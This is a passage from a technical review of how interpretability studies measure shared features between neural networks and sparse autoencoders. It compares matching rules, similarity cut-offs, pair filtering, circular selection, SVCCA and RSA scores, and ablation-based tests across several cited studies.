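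Whether the sixth face filter should count as shared depends on the question. Both networks detect faces, so the best-match rule counts all six filters as shared. One-to-one matching also accounts for how many units each network uses to detect them. This is useful for merging two networks unit by unit, but it deflates overlap if the question is which features both networks have learned.

### What the mutual rule leaves out

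The mutual rule treats both networks alike and does not force any unit into a pair. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses it to filter out one-sided matches between neurons. The general form of the rule keeps a pair if each neuron is among the other's $k$ most similar neurons, with $k = 1$ as the default.

Mutual matching can be too strict when several units are nearly interchangeable. If six face filters in one network are all most similar to the same filter in the other, only one of the six can have a mutual match. Small differences in similarity decide which one it is, and the other five count as unmatched despite having a good counterpart.

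It can also be too lenient, because being mutual doesn't make a pair similar. Suppose the networks are unrelated, with $N$ units each, and the entries of the matrix are independent. Units $i$ and $j$ form a mutual match if $S_{ij}$ is the largest of the $2N-1$ entries in its row and column, which has a probability of $1/(2N-1)$. The expected number of mutual matches is therefore

$$\frac{N^2}{2N-1} \approx \frac{N}{2}.$$

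About half the units would have a mutual match by chance, so a count of mutual matches is informative only with a cut-off or a null baseline, even for large models. The mean similarity of the pairs describes only the units that passed the filter. In the worked example, the mean of 0.75 excludes A2 and B2.

### SAEs trained from different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose used one-to-one matching to compare two SAEs trained on the output of the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160m. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the seed for their starting weights. Each had 32,768 latents and used TopK, which keeps only the $k$ most active latents on each token and sets the rest to zero.

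They ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the cosines between encoder vectors and once on those between decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. This cut-off excluded nearly all the latents on which the two runs disagreed. By this definition, 42% of latents were shared. The share was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, a larger language model.

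The cosines fell into two clusters. Pairs with high cosines tended to activate in similar contexts, while those with low cosines were usually unrelated in meaning. The average cosine was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder runs gave the same partner and 0.33 where they gave different ones. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

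An earlier blog post by EleutherAI, where both researchers work, gave the shared fraction as 53%. The paper reports 42% and does not explain the change, although the model, layer, dictionary size and definition appear to be the same. This gap of 11 percentage points is a reason not to read too much into small differences between studies.

These experiments compare two SAEs on one network, so the network's features are identical for both. Comparing two separately trained networks through their SAEs measures this variation between SAEs as well as any difference between the networks. With TopK SAEs like these, the measured overlap would probably be below 42% under the same criteria even if the networks represented the same features.

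In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, the shared fraction fell as the dictionary grew and as more latents were active per token, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs trained with a penalty on large activations overlapped more than TopK SAEs. This may partly explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU dictionaries, found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues, has a larger sample of seeds. In its main experiment, the team trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, the running sum that passes from one block of a transformer to the next. They chose one SAE as the anchor and counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to each of its latents. If latent $i$ had such a match in $X_i$ of them, its estimated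 probability of reappearing is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{95}.$$

The average was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The type of SAE strongly affected both groups. In the table below, explained variance is the share of the variation in the network's activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
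|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The most reproducible SAE was also the least accurate, so a high overlap between SAEs does not by itself mean that they describe the network well. The results agree with those of Paulo and Belrose on the type of SAE and the number of active latents, but only partly on dictionary size, because overlap did not always decline as the dictionary grew. On layer 7 of Pythia-160m, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, but on layer 4 of GPT-2, it fell from 22% to 9%.

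### Why the rule can move a mean but not the share above 0.7

Paulo and Belrose replaced the Hungarian algorithm with the best-match rule, and the shared fraction was essentially unchanged. Gerasimov and colleagues switched from best match to one-to-one. They divided the number of latents matched under both rules by the number matched under at least one, and got 0.978. In the worked matrix, by contrast, two units are above 0.7 under best match and one is under one-to-one.

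The two rules can disagree about a latent above the cut-off only if another latent competes for a partner. In the simplest case, two latents in A are both very similar to the same latent in B, which requires them to be fairly similar to each other. If their cosines with it are $c_1$ and $c_2$, the cosine between the two must be at least

$$c_1c_2 - \sqrt{(1-c_1^2)(1-c_2^2)}.$$

A1 and A2 have cosines of 0.90 and 0.85 to B1, so their cosine to each other is at least 0.54. If both cosines to B1 were 0.7, A1 and A2 could be perpendicular. Three latents with cosines of 0.7 to B1 can't all be perpendicular to each other, because their squared cosines would add up to 1.47 and the maximum is 1. Hubs above the cut-off are therefore rare unless the dictionary contains many similar latents. An SAE gains little from near-duplicate latents when it can use only a few latents per token, which may be why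 the two rules agree so closely here.

Switching matching rules can change many similarities below the cut-off without changing the number of latents above it. Suppose 42% of latents have a cosine of 0.9 with their partner under both rules, and the other 58% have 0.25 under one-to-one matching and 0.35 under best match. The mean rises from 0.52 to 0.58 under best match, but the share above 0.7 stays at 42%. Paulo and Belrose saw a weaker form of this pattern. Most latents had the same cosine under both rules, and the mean was only slightly higher under best match. The cosine rose only for latents whose most similar counterpart had been paired with another latent under one-to-one matching.

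This evidence covers decoder and encoder cosines between SAEs trained on the same activations. It does not apply to neurons, where Li and colleagues found larger differences between the rules, or to dictionaries of unequal size. It suggests that the choice of matching rule is unlikely to explain why one study finds 42% of latents shared while *How Pruning Reshapes Features* finds mutual matches for less than 4% at the same cut-off. Differences in the SAEs or in other parts of the procedures probably account for most of that gap.

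### Matching groups of units

All three rules look for a single counterpart to each unit, and superposition can leave neurons without one. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) analyses neurons that are weighted sums of uncorrelated features. If the features have equal variance and each neuron's weight vector has length 1, the correlation between two neurons is the dot product of their weight vectors. A neuron that responds to only one feature therefore has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with a neuron that mixes that feature equally with $n-1$ others, or 0.58 for a mixture of three features.

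The correlation can be low even if both networks mix the same number of features. Suppose the neurons in A combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while those in B combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Two neurons that share one feature have a correlation of 0.5. At a cut-off of 0.7, the overlap is zero under every pairing rule, although the networks share all the features except possibly those at the ends of the list.

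To see whether training produces such arrangements, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks with 8, 16 or 32 neurons to represent 64 sparse features. Almost every neuron's mixture of shared features had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network. Replacing the neurons with SAE latents sharply raised one-to-one scores for networks with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered the score for those with 8, possibly because the two 8-neuron networks represented few of the same features.

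Li and colleagues had found signs of the same thing in image classifiers. They predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units predicted one unit almost as well as all the units together. In the third to fifth layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, so small groups could not explain the low matches there.

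SAE latents can have this problem too. Take three latents in one SAE that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and three in another with these directions:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2).$$

Both sets are mutually perpendicular and span the same space, but every cosine between them is either 0.67 or −0.33. No pair reaches 0.7.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are like this: each SAE describes the same region of activation space with a different set of directions. Their first piece of evidence is the effective rank of the decoder vectors, which measures how many dimensions a set of vectors uses substantially. For singular values $\sigma_k$ (the amounts by which the vectors extend along each of their main axes), it is

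$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

In sets of equal size, the effective rank of unstable latents was 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The main axes of the unstable latents from one seed also captured the unstable latents from other seeds well.

The team then built an artificial case with known true features. They placed 80 features throughout a 32-dimensional space and confined another 20 to a single plane, then generated each activation by adding eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 features almost perfectly. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the SAEs' agreement on the plane itself was well above chance.

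The artificial case shows that a shared subspace can produce unstable latents, but real unstable latents are spread over many more dimensions. Their effective rank of 59–65% corresponds to about 450–500 dimensions, and agreement on such a large subspace constrains individual features much less than agreement on a plane does. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises from a shared subspace.

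They also found that unstable latents matter less to the network's output. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing unstable latents had much less effect on reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The usual overlap figure weights every latent equally, so it underestimates how far the SAEs agree on the latents that most affect the output.

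Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, had earlier developed a theory for matching groups of neurons. Each neuron's activations over a set of inputs form a vector $z$. A group $X$ in one network matches a group $Y$ in the other if every neuron in each group is close to a weighted sum of the neurons in the other:

$$\text{dist}\big(z_x, \text{span}(z_Y)\big) \le \varepsilon\lVert z_x\rVert \quad \text{and} \quad \text{dist}\big(z_y, \text{span}(z_X)\big) \le \varepsilon\lVert z_y\rVert.$$

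The groups can differ in size, so six face filters can match five. Combining two matches always gives another match, so there is a single largest one. To find it, the algorithm starts with all the neurons and repeatedly removes any that the remaining neurons in the other network can't reproduce closely enough, stopping when there are no more to remove. The overall similarity is the share of neurons that remain. Wang and colleagues also look for simple matches, which can't be broken down into smaller ones.

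Wang and colleagues applied subspace matching to two families of image classifiers, VGG and ResNet. In most convolutional layers very few neurons were matched, and in deep networks the share was almost zero. Layers near the input or output were more similar, but even there small simple matches were rare. Wang and colleagues were unsure whether the networks had learned different representations or subspace matching was a poor way to compare them.

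The 2018 study's criterion is strict. For a single pair of neurons, an error of $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a cosine of $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$, so even $\varepsilon = 0.5$ requires a cosine of 0.87. Every neuron in the group must also pass the test individually, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues measured how well a subspace fits the latents as a whole. They also compared SAEs on the same network, while the 2018 study compared separate networks. The low similarity found in 2018 is therefore compatible with the later finding of reproducible subspaces.

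Group matching can also inflate overlap, because a large group can reproduce almost any activation pattern if there are few inputs. For example, with 512 neurons in each layer and 512 inputs, the activation vectors of either layer would normally span every possible pattern over those inputs. Any two such layers would match perfectly, even if unrelated. The method is informative only when the inputs far outnumber the neurons.

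### Soft matching for networks of different sizes

Khosla and Williams propose soft matching for networks with different numbers of units. Each unit of A has a weight of $1/n_A$ and each unit of B a weight of $1/n_B$. A unit may divide its weight among several partners, but every unit in both networks must use up exactly its own weight. The score is the highest total similarity under these conditions:

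$$\max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} S_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_A}, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_B}, \quad P_{ij} \ge 0.$$

If we remove B2 from the worked matrix, for instance, A has three units with a weight of 1/3 each and B has two with a weight of 1/2 each. A1 gives all its weight to B1 and A3 gives all its weight to B3. A2 has to divide its weight equally between them, so the score is

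$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.90) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.85) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.10) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.60) \approx 0.66.$$

The best-match rule gives 0.78 from A and 0.75 from B. Soft matching gives the same result in both directions, and it limits the effect of hubs because B1 can receive only half of the total weight. It also removes the advantage of wide networks. In the example with X, Y and Z, X and Z score 0.5 because half of Z's weight has to go to units that have nothing in common with X.

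Khosla and Williams show that soft matching reduces to one-to-one matching when the networks are of equal size. It can therefore still force leftover features to pair with each other, and the original three-by-three matrix still gives 0.55.

Researchers also compute the final score in different ways. Suppose one latent in B activates on a rare kind of token, and two latents in A each activate on a different half of those tokens. Each of A's latents correlates at about 0.71 with B's latent, so Khosla and Williams's score is about 0.71. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) first uses the weights to blend the units of one network, then correlates each blend with a unit in the other. A's two latents together reproduce the one in B, so this version gives a score of 1.

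## Thresholds and filters that decide which pairs count

Once a pairing rule has given each unit a partner, a cut-off $\tau$ turns the spread of similarities into one percentage. If $p(s)$ is the density of pairs at similarity $s$, then

$$\text{overlap}(\tau) = \int_\tau^1 p(s)\,ds, \qquad \frac{d\,\text{overlap}}{d\tau} = -p(\tau).$$

Moving the cut-off changes the measured overlap much only if many pairs have similarities close to it. Suppose 40% of pairs have cosines between 0.85 and 0.95 and the rest have cosines between 0.2 and 0.4. Every cut-off between 0.4 and 0.85 gives an overlap of 40%. If the cosines are instead spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, a cut-off of 0.5 gives 62.5%, 0.7 gives 37.5% and 0.9 gives 12.5%.

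In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, the cosines fell into two clusters, so 0.7 was a reasonable cut-off. The cosines for other SAEs are spread more smoothly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors from a language model with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. It also required the encoder and decoder matchings to agree before counting a latent as shared, but it varied the cut-off on the two cosines. The table below shows the results for 50 million vectors. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens.

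| Model and SAE type | Same partner, no cut-off | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 82% | 62% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 85% | 73% | 49% | 18% |
| Pythia-160m, ReLU | 80% | 66% | 42% | 32% |
| Pythia-160m, BatchTopK | 69% | 62% | 38% | 15% |

For the BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B, the same matching gives an overlap of 73% or 18%, depending on the cut-off. The cut-off also changes which type of SAE looks more reproducible on that model, with BatchTopK ahead at 0.3 and 0.5 but behind at 0.7. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, raising the cut-off lowered the share of stable latents for every SAE type but did not change the order of the types. A ranking that holds across a range of cut-offs is much better evidence than one taken at a single cut-off.

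### Cut-offs on different scales

Two studies can use the same cut-off of 0.7 and count different things. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports two proportions of latents at this value. The "fraction paired" includes a latent if its decoder vector has a cosine above 0.7 with any decoder vector in the other SAE. The "shared features" must also pass a stricter test on both encoder and decoder, so their proportion cannot exceed the fraction paired.

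*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a threshold of 0.7 to decoder cosines only, under the best-match rule. It calls a latent stable if it has a match in every other seed and unstable if it has a match in none. The main experiments use two other seeds and a further check uses four. Using more seeds makes the criterion for stability stricter. If a latent has a 75% chance of reappearing in any one seed, independently of the others, it counts as stable 56% of the time with two other seeds and 32% of the time with four.

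*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.9, which allows an angle of about 26 degrees between two decoder vectors. A cut-off of 0.7 allows about 46 degrees. At 0.9, SAEs with 16,384 latents and different seeds had an overlap of 19.8% after training on about 200 million activation vectors. This figure excludes latents that were never active during training. Removing them from the denominator raises the overlap without adding matches. For example, if 4,000 of 16,384 latents have a match and another 4,000 are never active, the overlap is 24% of all latents but 32% of the active ones.

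Gurnee and colleagues set a cut-off of 0.5 on excess correlation, which is a neuron's best-match correlation minus its best-match correlation with a randomly rotated version of the other layer. If the correlation with the rotated layer is 0.1, the neuron needs a raw correlation of 0.6 to pass, and if it is 0.3, the neuron needs 0.8. This is stricter than requiring a raw correlation of 0.5, by an amount that varies between neurons.

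Lan and colleagues removed pairs with a raw correlation below 0.1. With 30,000 tokens, this threshold is about three times the highest correlation that very active latents would reach by chance. It filters out few chance matches between latents that activate on fewer than ten tokens, since one shared token can be enough to raise their correlation above 0.1.

These cut-offs cannot be converted into one another. A correlation of 0.7 means that one unit's activations account for about half the variance of the other's on a particular set of inputs. A decoder cosine of 0.7 describes how similar the latents' contributions to the layer are when they are active, whether or not they are active on the same inputs.

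### Filtering pairs before comparing their geometry

Work by Lan and colleagues shows that a filter can affect the result even more than a cut-off. They compared separately trained language models, including Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, two generations of Google's Gemma models, and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. They hypothesized that the latents two models share are arranged similarly, with latents for related concepts in similar positions relative to one another, but they did not expect entire dictionaries to agree.

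The procedure has several stages:

1. Run the same text through both models and pair each latent with the one in the other SAE that has the highest activation correlation. The main comparisons used 30,000 tokens for Pythia, 22,500 for Gemma and 10,000 for Llama.
2. Look at the five tokens that activate each latent most strongly. Remove pairs whose latents respond to punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding, which Lan and colleagues call non-concept features.
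3. Keep a pair only if the two latents have at least one of their top five tokens in common.
4. Remove pairs in which several latents chose the same partner, as well as those with a correlation below 0.1.
5. Compare the decoder vectors of the remaining latents.

Filtering typically left about 20% of the pairs. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, removing the non-concept pairs left 8,170 of 32,768, and removing the many-to-one pairs reduced this to 4,796, or 15% of the original pairs. For the Llama models, 7% were left.

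Lan and colleagues used two scores that rotation does not change. Let $X$ and $Y$ be matrices with one kept latent per row, arranged so that row $i$ of $Y$ is the partner of row $i$ of $X$. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each matrix to the axes along which its rows extend most. These reduced matrices are $U_X$ and $U_Y$. It then looks for the weighted combinations of axes that agree best across the pairs:

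$$\max_{a,b}\ \text{corr}(U_X a,\ U_Y b).$$

It repeats this for further combinations that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, then averages the correlations to get the score. Two identical sets of vectors score 1, even if one has been rotated.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates the distance $\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert$ between every two latents in one SAE and the distance $\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert$ between their partners in the other. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. It is high when the distances rank similarly in both models, for example when a latent for "king" is closer to one for "queen" than to one for "Tuesday" in both.

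Lan and colleagues measured an SVCCA score of 0.70 between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same latents at random. The corresponding RSA scores were 0.195 and about 0.0004. Middle layers were generally the most similar, while comparisons involving the first layer were not significant. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) later applied a version of the method to the same two models. Its highest SVCCA score was 0.73 with one-to-one matching and 0.69 with best match, while random pairings scored between 0.005 and 0.034.

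Filtering raised some of the scores a lot. Removing many-to-one pairs raised the SVCCA score between layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m from 0.03 to 0.35. In another test, Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs from different seeds on a one-layer TinyStories model, which was trained on children's stories. Removing pairs that responded to full stops and padding raised the score from 0.73 to 0.94.

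### What the random pairings rule out

A score above the random baseline shows that the real pairing contains information about how the decoder vectors are arranged. However, a baseline of random pairings does not account for the selection of which pairs count.

This could matter if the selection pairs latents that are similar in some way other than the concept they represent. Suppose the main axis of the decoder vectors separates common latents from rare ones in both models. Any rule that tends to pair latents of similar frequency would then give a high SVCCA score, even if it matched latents for different concepts. Random pairing would destroy the agreement in frequency, so the original score would look significant by comparison. A permutation null that included the pairing and filtering would preserve some of that agreement.

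The number of latents also affects the baseline, as Lan and colleagues' results for groups of related concepts show. They selected latents whose top tokens appeared in a list of keywords for a concept, such as emotions, then scored the real and random pairings within each group. The table gives their results for layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m. The last column is a calculation explained below.

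| Concept | Pairs | SVCCA, real pairing | SVCCA, random pairing | RSA, real pairing | Chance level for a single axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

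The random score rises from 0.05 to 0.15 as the number of pairs falls from 228 to 24. The real scores are still well above it, so group size can't explain these results. But because the random score depends on group size, scores for groups of different sizes are not directly comparable. In the Gemma models, a score of 0.39 for 21 latents about countries was not significant (p = 0.07), whereas 0.30 for 51 latents about nature was (p = 0.01).

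The random scores also contain a clue about what SVCCA measured here. If we take one axis from each SAE and shuffle the pairing of $n$ latents, the average size of the correlation between their positions is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi(n-1)}}.$$

This gives the values in the last column, which almost exactly match the published random scores. Averaging over more axes would give much higher values, because canonical correlation finds combinations of axes that happen to agree. With ten axes from each SAE, random pairings of 24 latents would score around 0.6. The published scores therefore appear to compare only one axis from each SAE.

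If so, the 0.70 for the Gemma models means that the latents have similar positions along one main axis in each SAE, which is a much weaker result than agreement across a whole subspace. It would also help explain why RSA, which uses distances in all dimensions, gave only 0.195.

Neither score estimates the overlap between the full dictionaries. The 0.70 describes only the pairs that passed the filters. The share of pairs kept isn't a good estimate either, because both models might share many of the punctuation latents that the filter removes. That share also depends heavily on the SAEs. When Lan and colleagues trained their own SAEs on 100 million tokens, only about 2–4% of pairs remained, compared with 20–30% for publicly available SAEs. The public SAEs for Pythia were trained on about 8 billion tokens.

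### Circular selection and held-out data

Circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data to select what to test and then to test it, as *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* explains. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* shows how large the bias can be with a simulation of 160 samples in two classes. Each sample has 20,000 random measurements unrelated to its class, so no classifier can do better than 50% on average. When the researchers used all the samples to choose the measurements that differed between the classes, the test accuracy was 91%. When they used only the training samples, it was between 45% and 56%.

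Pairing latents by their highest correlation and then averaging the pairs' correlations on the same tokens inflates the average. Lan and colleagues report an average activation correlation of 0.66 for the 7% of Llama pairs that passed their filters. This average is partly a result of selection, since the pairing rule favored high correlations and the filter removed the lowest ones.

Choosing the partners, filters and cut-off on one set of documents and calculating the score on another guards against chance matches. If every latent activates on just one of 30,000 tokens, about two thirds have a perfect match by chance in an unrelated network. On another 30,000 tokens, a given pair has only a 1 in 30,000 chance of activating on the same token again, so held-out data would rule out almost all of these matches. It would not remove correlations that recur in every text, such as the one between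 a latent for full stops and a latent for all punctuation.

Lan and colleagues' SVCCA scores are less vulnerable to this problem because the pairing uses activations while the score uses decoder weights. *Neural representations of situations and mental states are composed of sums* defends a selection step in brain imaging on the same grounds, arguing that selection and testing can use the same data because the result depends on a third variable not used in the selection.

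The defence against circularity is stronger for the choice of partners, which never uses the weights, than for the choice of filters. Lan and colleagues removed non-concept pairs after noticing that they greatly reduced the similarity scores. They also reported one-to-one pairs in the main text because most layer pairs scored slightly higher that way. The scores therefore influenced which pairs were selected, which can make the result circular. Applying the same filters to several pairs of models reduces this risk, but fixing the filters on one pair of models before looking at the others would be a cleaner test.

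Lan and colleagues checked that removing pairs doesn't always raise the score. In ten runs on TinyStories, they filtered out latents that responded to seven randomly chosen tokens instead of full stops and padding, and the score stayed at 0.73. This rules out an effect of filtering alone, but it's a weak test of the particular filter they used, because a random selection should not favour high-scoring pairs. Seven random tokens also probably affect far fewer latents than full stops and padding do.

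Another result from the same experiment supports the filter better. The two TinyStories SAEs were trained on the same model, so their decoder vectors share a coordinate system. When Lan and colleagues paired latents by cosine similarity instead of activation correlation, no two latents shared a partner, the average cosine was 0.9 and the SVCCA score was 0.92. That score is circular because the latents were paired by their weights, but the high cosines are direct evidence that most latents had a close counterpart. The lower score of 0.73 probably reflects mistakes in the pairing by activations, which the filter then removed.

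Lan and colleagues suggest that activation correlation can mistakenly pair latents for different concepts. For example, one latent may activate on an exclamation mark because of a name earlier in the sentence, while another activates on the same mark because the sentence is about food. On this view, filtering corrects a deflated score in TinyStories, but it is harder to tell whether the same applies to separately trained models, which have no common coordinate system to check against.

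Son and colleagues also say that filtering did not artificially boost their scores. They point out that the highest average activation correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.74 while many weaker ones fell. This evidence is inconclusive because they used activation correlation to choose the pairs.

### What it means to pass 0.7

Two studies from late 2026 test what a cosine above or below 0.7 implies. In one, Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on less data and measured separately whether the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for a latent and how similar the latent was to that partner. For a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B, the two matchings chose the same partner for 66.6% of latents, but only 2.2% also had both cosines above 0.7. With 50 million activation vectors, these figures rose to 83.5% and 28.9%.

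The Hungarian algorithm chooses partners by comparing the available candidates, so the two matchings can agree on a partner that isn't very similar. The average decoder cosine at 5 million was 0.45, which is well below 0.7 but far above the roughly 0.1 expected for random directions in a model of this width. An overlap of 2.2% therefore doesn't mean that the other latents were unrelated to the reference SAE. Many may have been moving toward the same directions, in which case the overlap partly measures how far training had progressed. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* likewise found that overlap between seeds rose with the amount of training.

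Agreement without a high cosine is poor evidence of a shared feature. Ghosh and colleagues describe a pair with a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6 in which one latent responded to medical terms and the other to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a cosine above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs. They give only one example from each of these ranges. In two of the three pairs they list, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different weights, so the agreement may partly come from a shared starting point.

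Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the total amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it converges to the same latents as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that all optimal SAEs have the same latents, apart from their order, and that training finds one of these SAEs. SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents, which is a reason to doubt that both assumptions hold in practice.

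Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched latents have the same effect on a network's output. He used two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings. After pairing the latents one-to-one by decoder cosine, he subtracted one latent's contribution from the layer, ran the rest of the network and recorded the change in the output, $\delta$. He then did the same with its partner, which gave a change of $\delta'$. The pair passed if

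$$\frac{\sum\lVert \delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert \delta\rVert^2} \le 0.25,$$

where the sums run over a set of held-out images. This allows the difference between the two effects to be at most half the size of the first effect.

| Setting | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs with the same effect | Share of pairs above 0.7 with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 latents | 20% | 12% | 59% |
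| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 latents | 52% | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents | 79% | 70% | 89% |

Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7. In these settings, the usual cut-off therefore included every pair with the same effect, but it also included some pairs without it, which inflated the overlap in effects. When Li shuffled the partners, none of the 4,608 pairs passed, so the original matches that passed were not due to chance.

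The geometry shows why 0.7 is too low for this purpose. Let $c$ be the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the cosine between the two latents' activations, and $r$ the size of the partner's activations relative to the first latent's. At the layer where the latents act, the error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

which is lowest when $r = c\rho$ and then equals $1 - c^2\rho^2$. With a decoder cosine of 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even if the latents activate on exactly the same parts of every image. Bringing it down to 0.25 requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. Later parts of the network can change the error, but usually not by enough to reverse the outcome.

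A high decoder cosine isn't sufficient either. Li made copies of the SAEs in which each latent kept its decoder vector but received another latent's encoder. The decoder cosines were all 1, yet none of the 640 pairs passed, because the latents activated in the wrong places. He also fitted cut-offs in a separate development setting, getting 0.96 for the decoder cosine and 0.71 for the encoder cosine. Without further adjustment, these cut-offs misclassified only 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each of the other three settings. Circular selection can't provide this evidence that cut-offs hold outside the setting used to fit them.

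A latent without a close match could still correspond to several latents in the other SAE. To allow for this, Li fitted a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE to each latent's contribution. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 pairs in which at least one cosine was 0.7 or lower, and at most 11 of these passed with the weighted sum as the replacement. By this measure, splitting a latent into several others explains few of the failures.

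The tolerance of 0.25 is also a cut-off. Lowering it to 0.1 reduced the share of pairs that passed from 12% to 7.5% in layer 6 of DINOv2, and from 70% to 61% in layer 11. Raising it to 0.5 increased the shares to 16% and 75%. These shares changed less than Ghosh and colleagues' overlaps did between cosines of 0.3 and 0.7, and the order of the settings stayed the same. All of Li's comparisons are between SAEs on the same vision model, so they don't show how often latents from separately trained networks have the same effect.

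## Raw directions, shared starting weights and learned rotations

Li's ablation tests compared SAEs on the same vision model, so their decoder vectors shared a coordinate system. Separately trained networks may not share one, in which case raw cosine similarity can understate their agreement by an amount that depends on the rotation between their coordinate systems.

Suppose network B has exactly the same features as network A, and its activations differ from A's only by a rotation $R$. If a latent in A has the unit decoder vector $u$, the raw cosine between $u$ and its counterpart in B is $u^{\top}Ru$. Averaged over all directions, this is

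$$\frac{\text{tr}(R)}{d},$$

where $\text{tr}(R)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $R$ and $d$ is the number of dimensions. Without a rotation the average is 1. For a random rotation it is close to 0, and at $d$ = 512 the individual cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.04. A cut-off of 0.7 would then give an overlap of zero for two networks that share every feature.

A smaller rotation can also hide matches. McCann compared one Pythia-70m network early in its training, at step 3,000, with the same network at the end, at step 143,000. The fitted rotation was 16.81 from the identity matrix $I$, which stands for no rotation. Since

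$$\lVert R - I\rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\text{tr}(R),$$

the trace was about 371 and the average cosine 0.72. If the rotation were the only change, a latent that had kept its meaning throughout would typically have a raw cosine just above the usual cut-off of 0.7, and many would fall below it. In a post about the study, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann calls this the most dubious part of the experiment, because it covers one layer and one pair of checkpoints.

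### Fitting a rotation

The usual remedy is an orthogonal Procrustes fit, which finds the rotation that brings B's activations as close as possible to A's:

1. Run the same $n$ inputs through both networks. Put the activations in two matrices, $A$ and $B$, with one row per input and one column per dimension, and subtract each column's mean.
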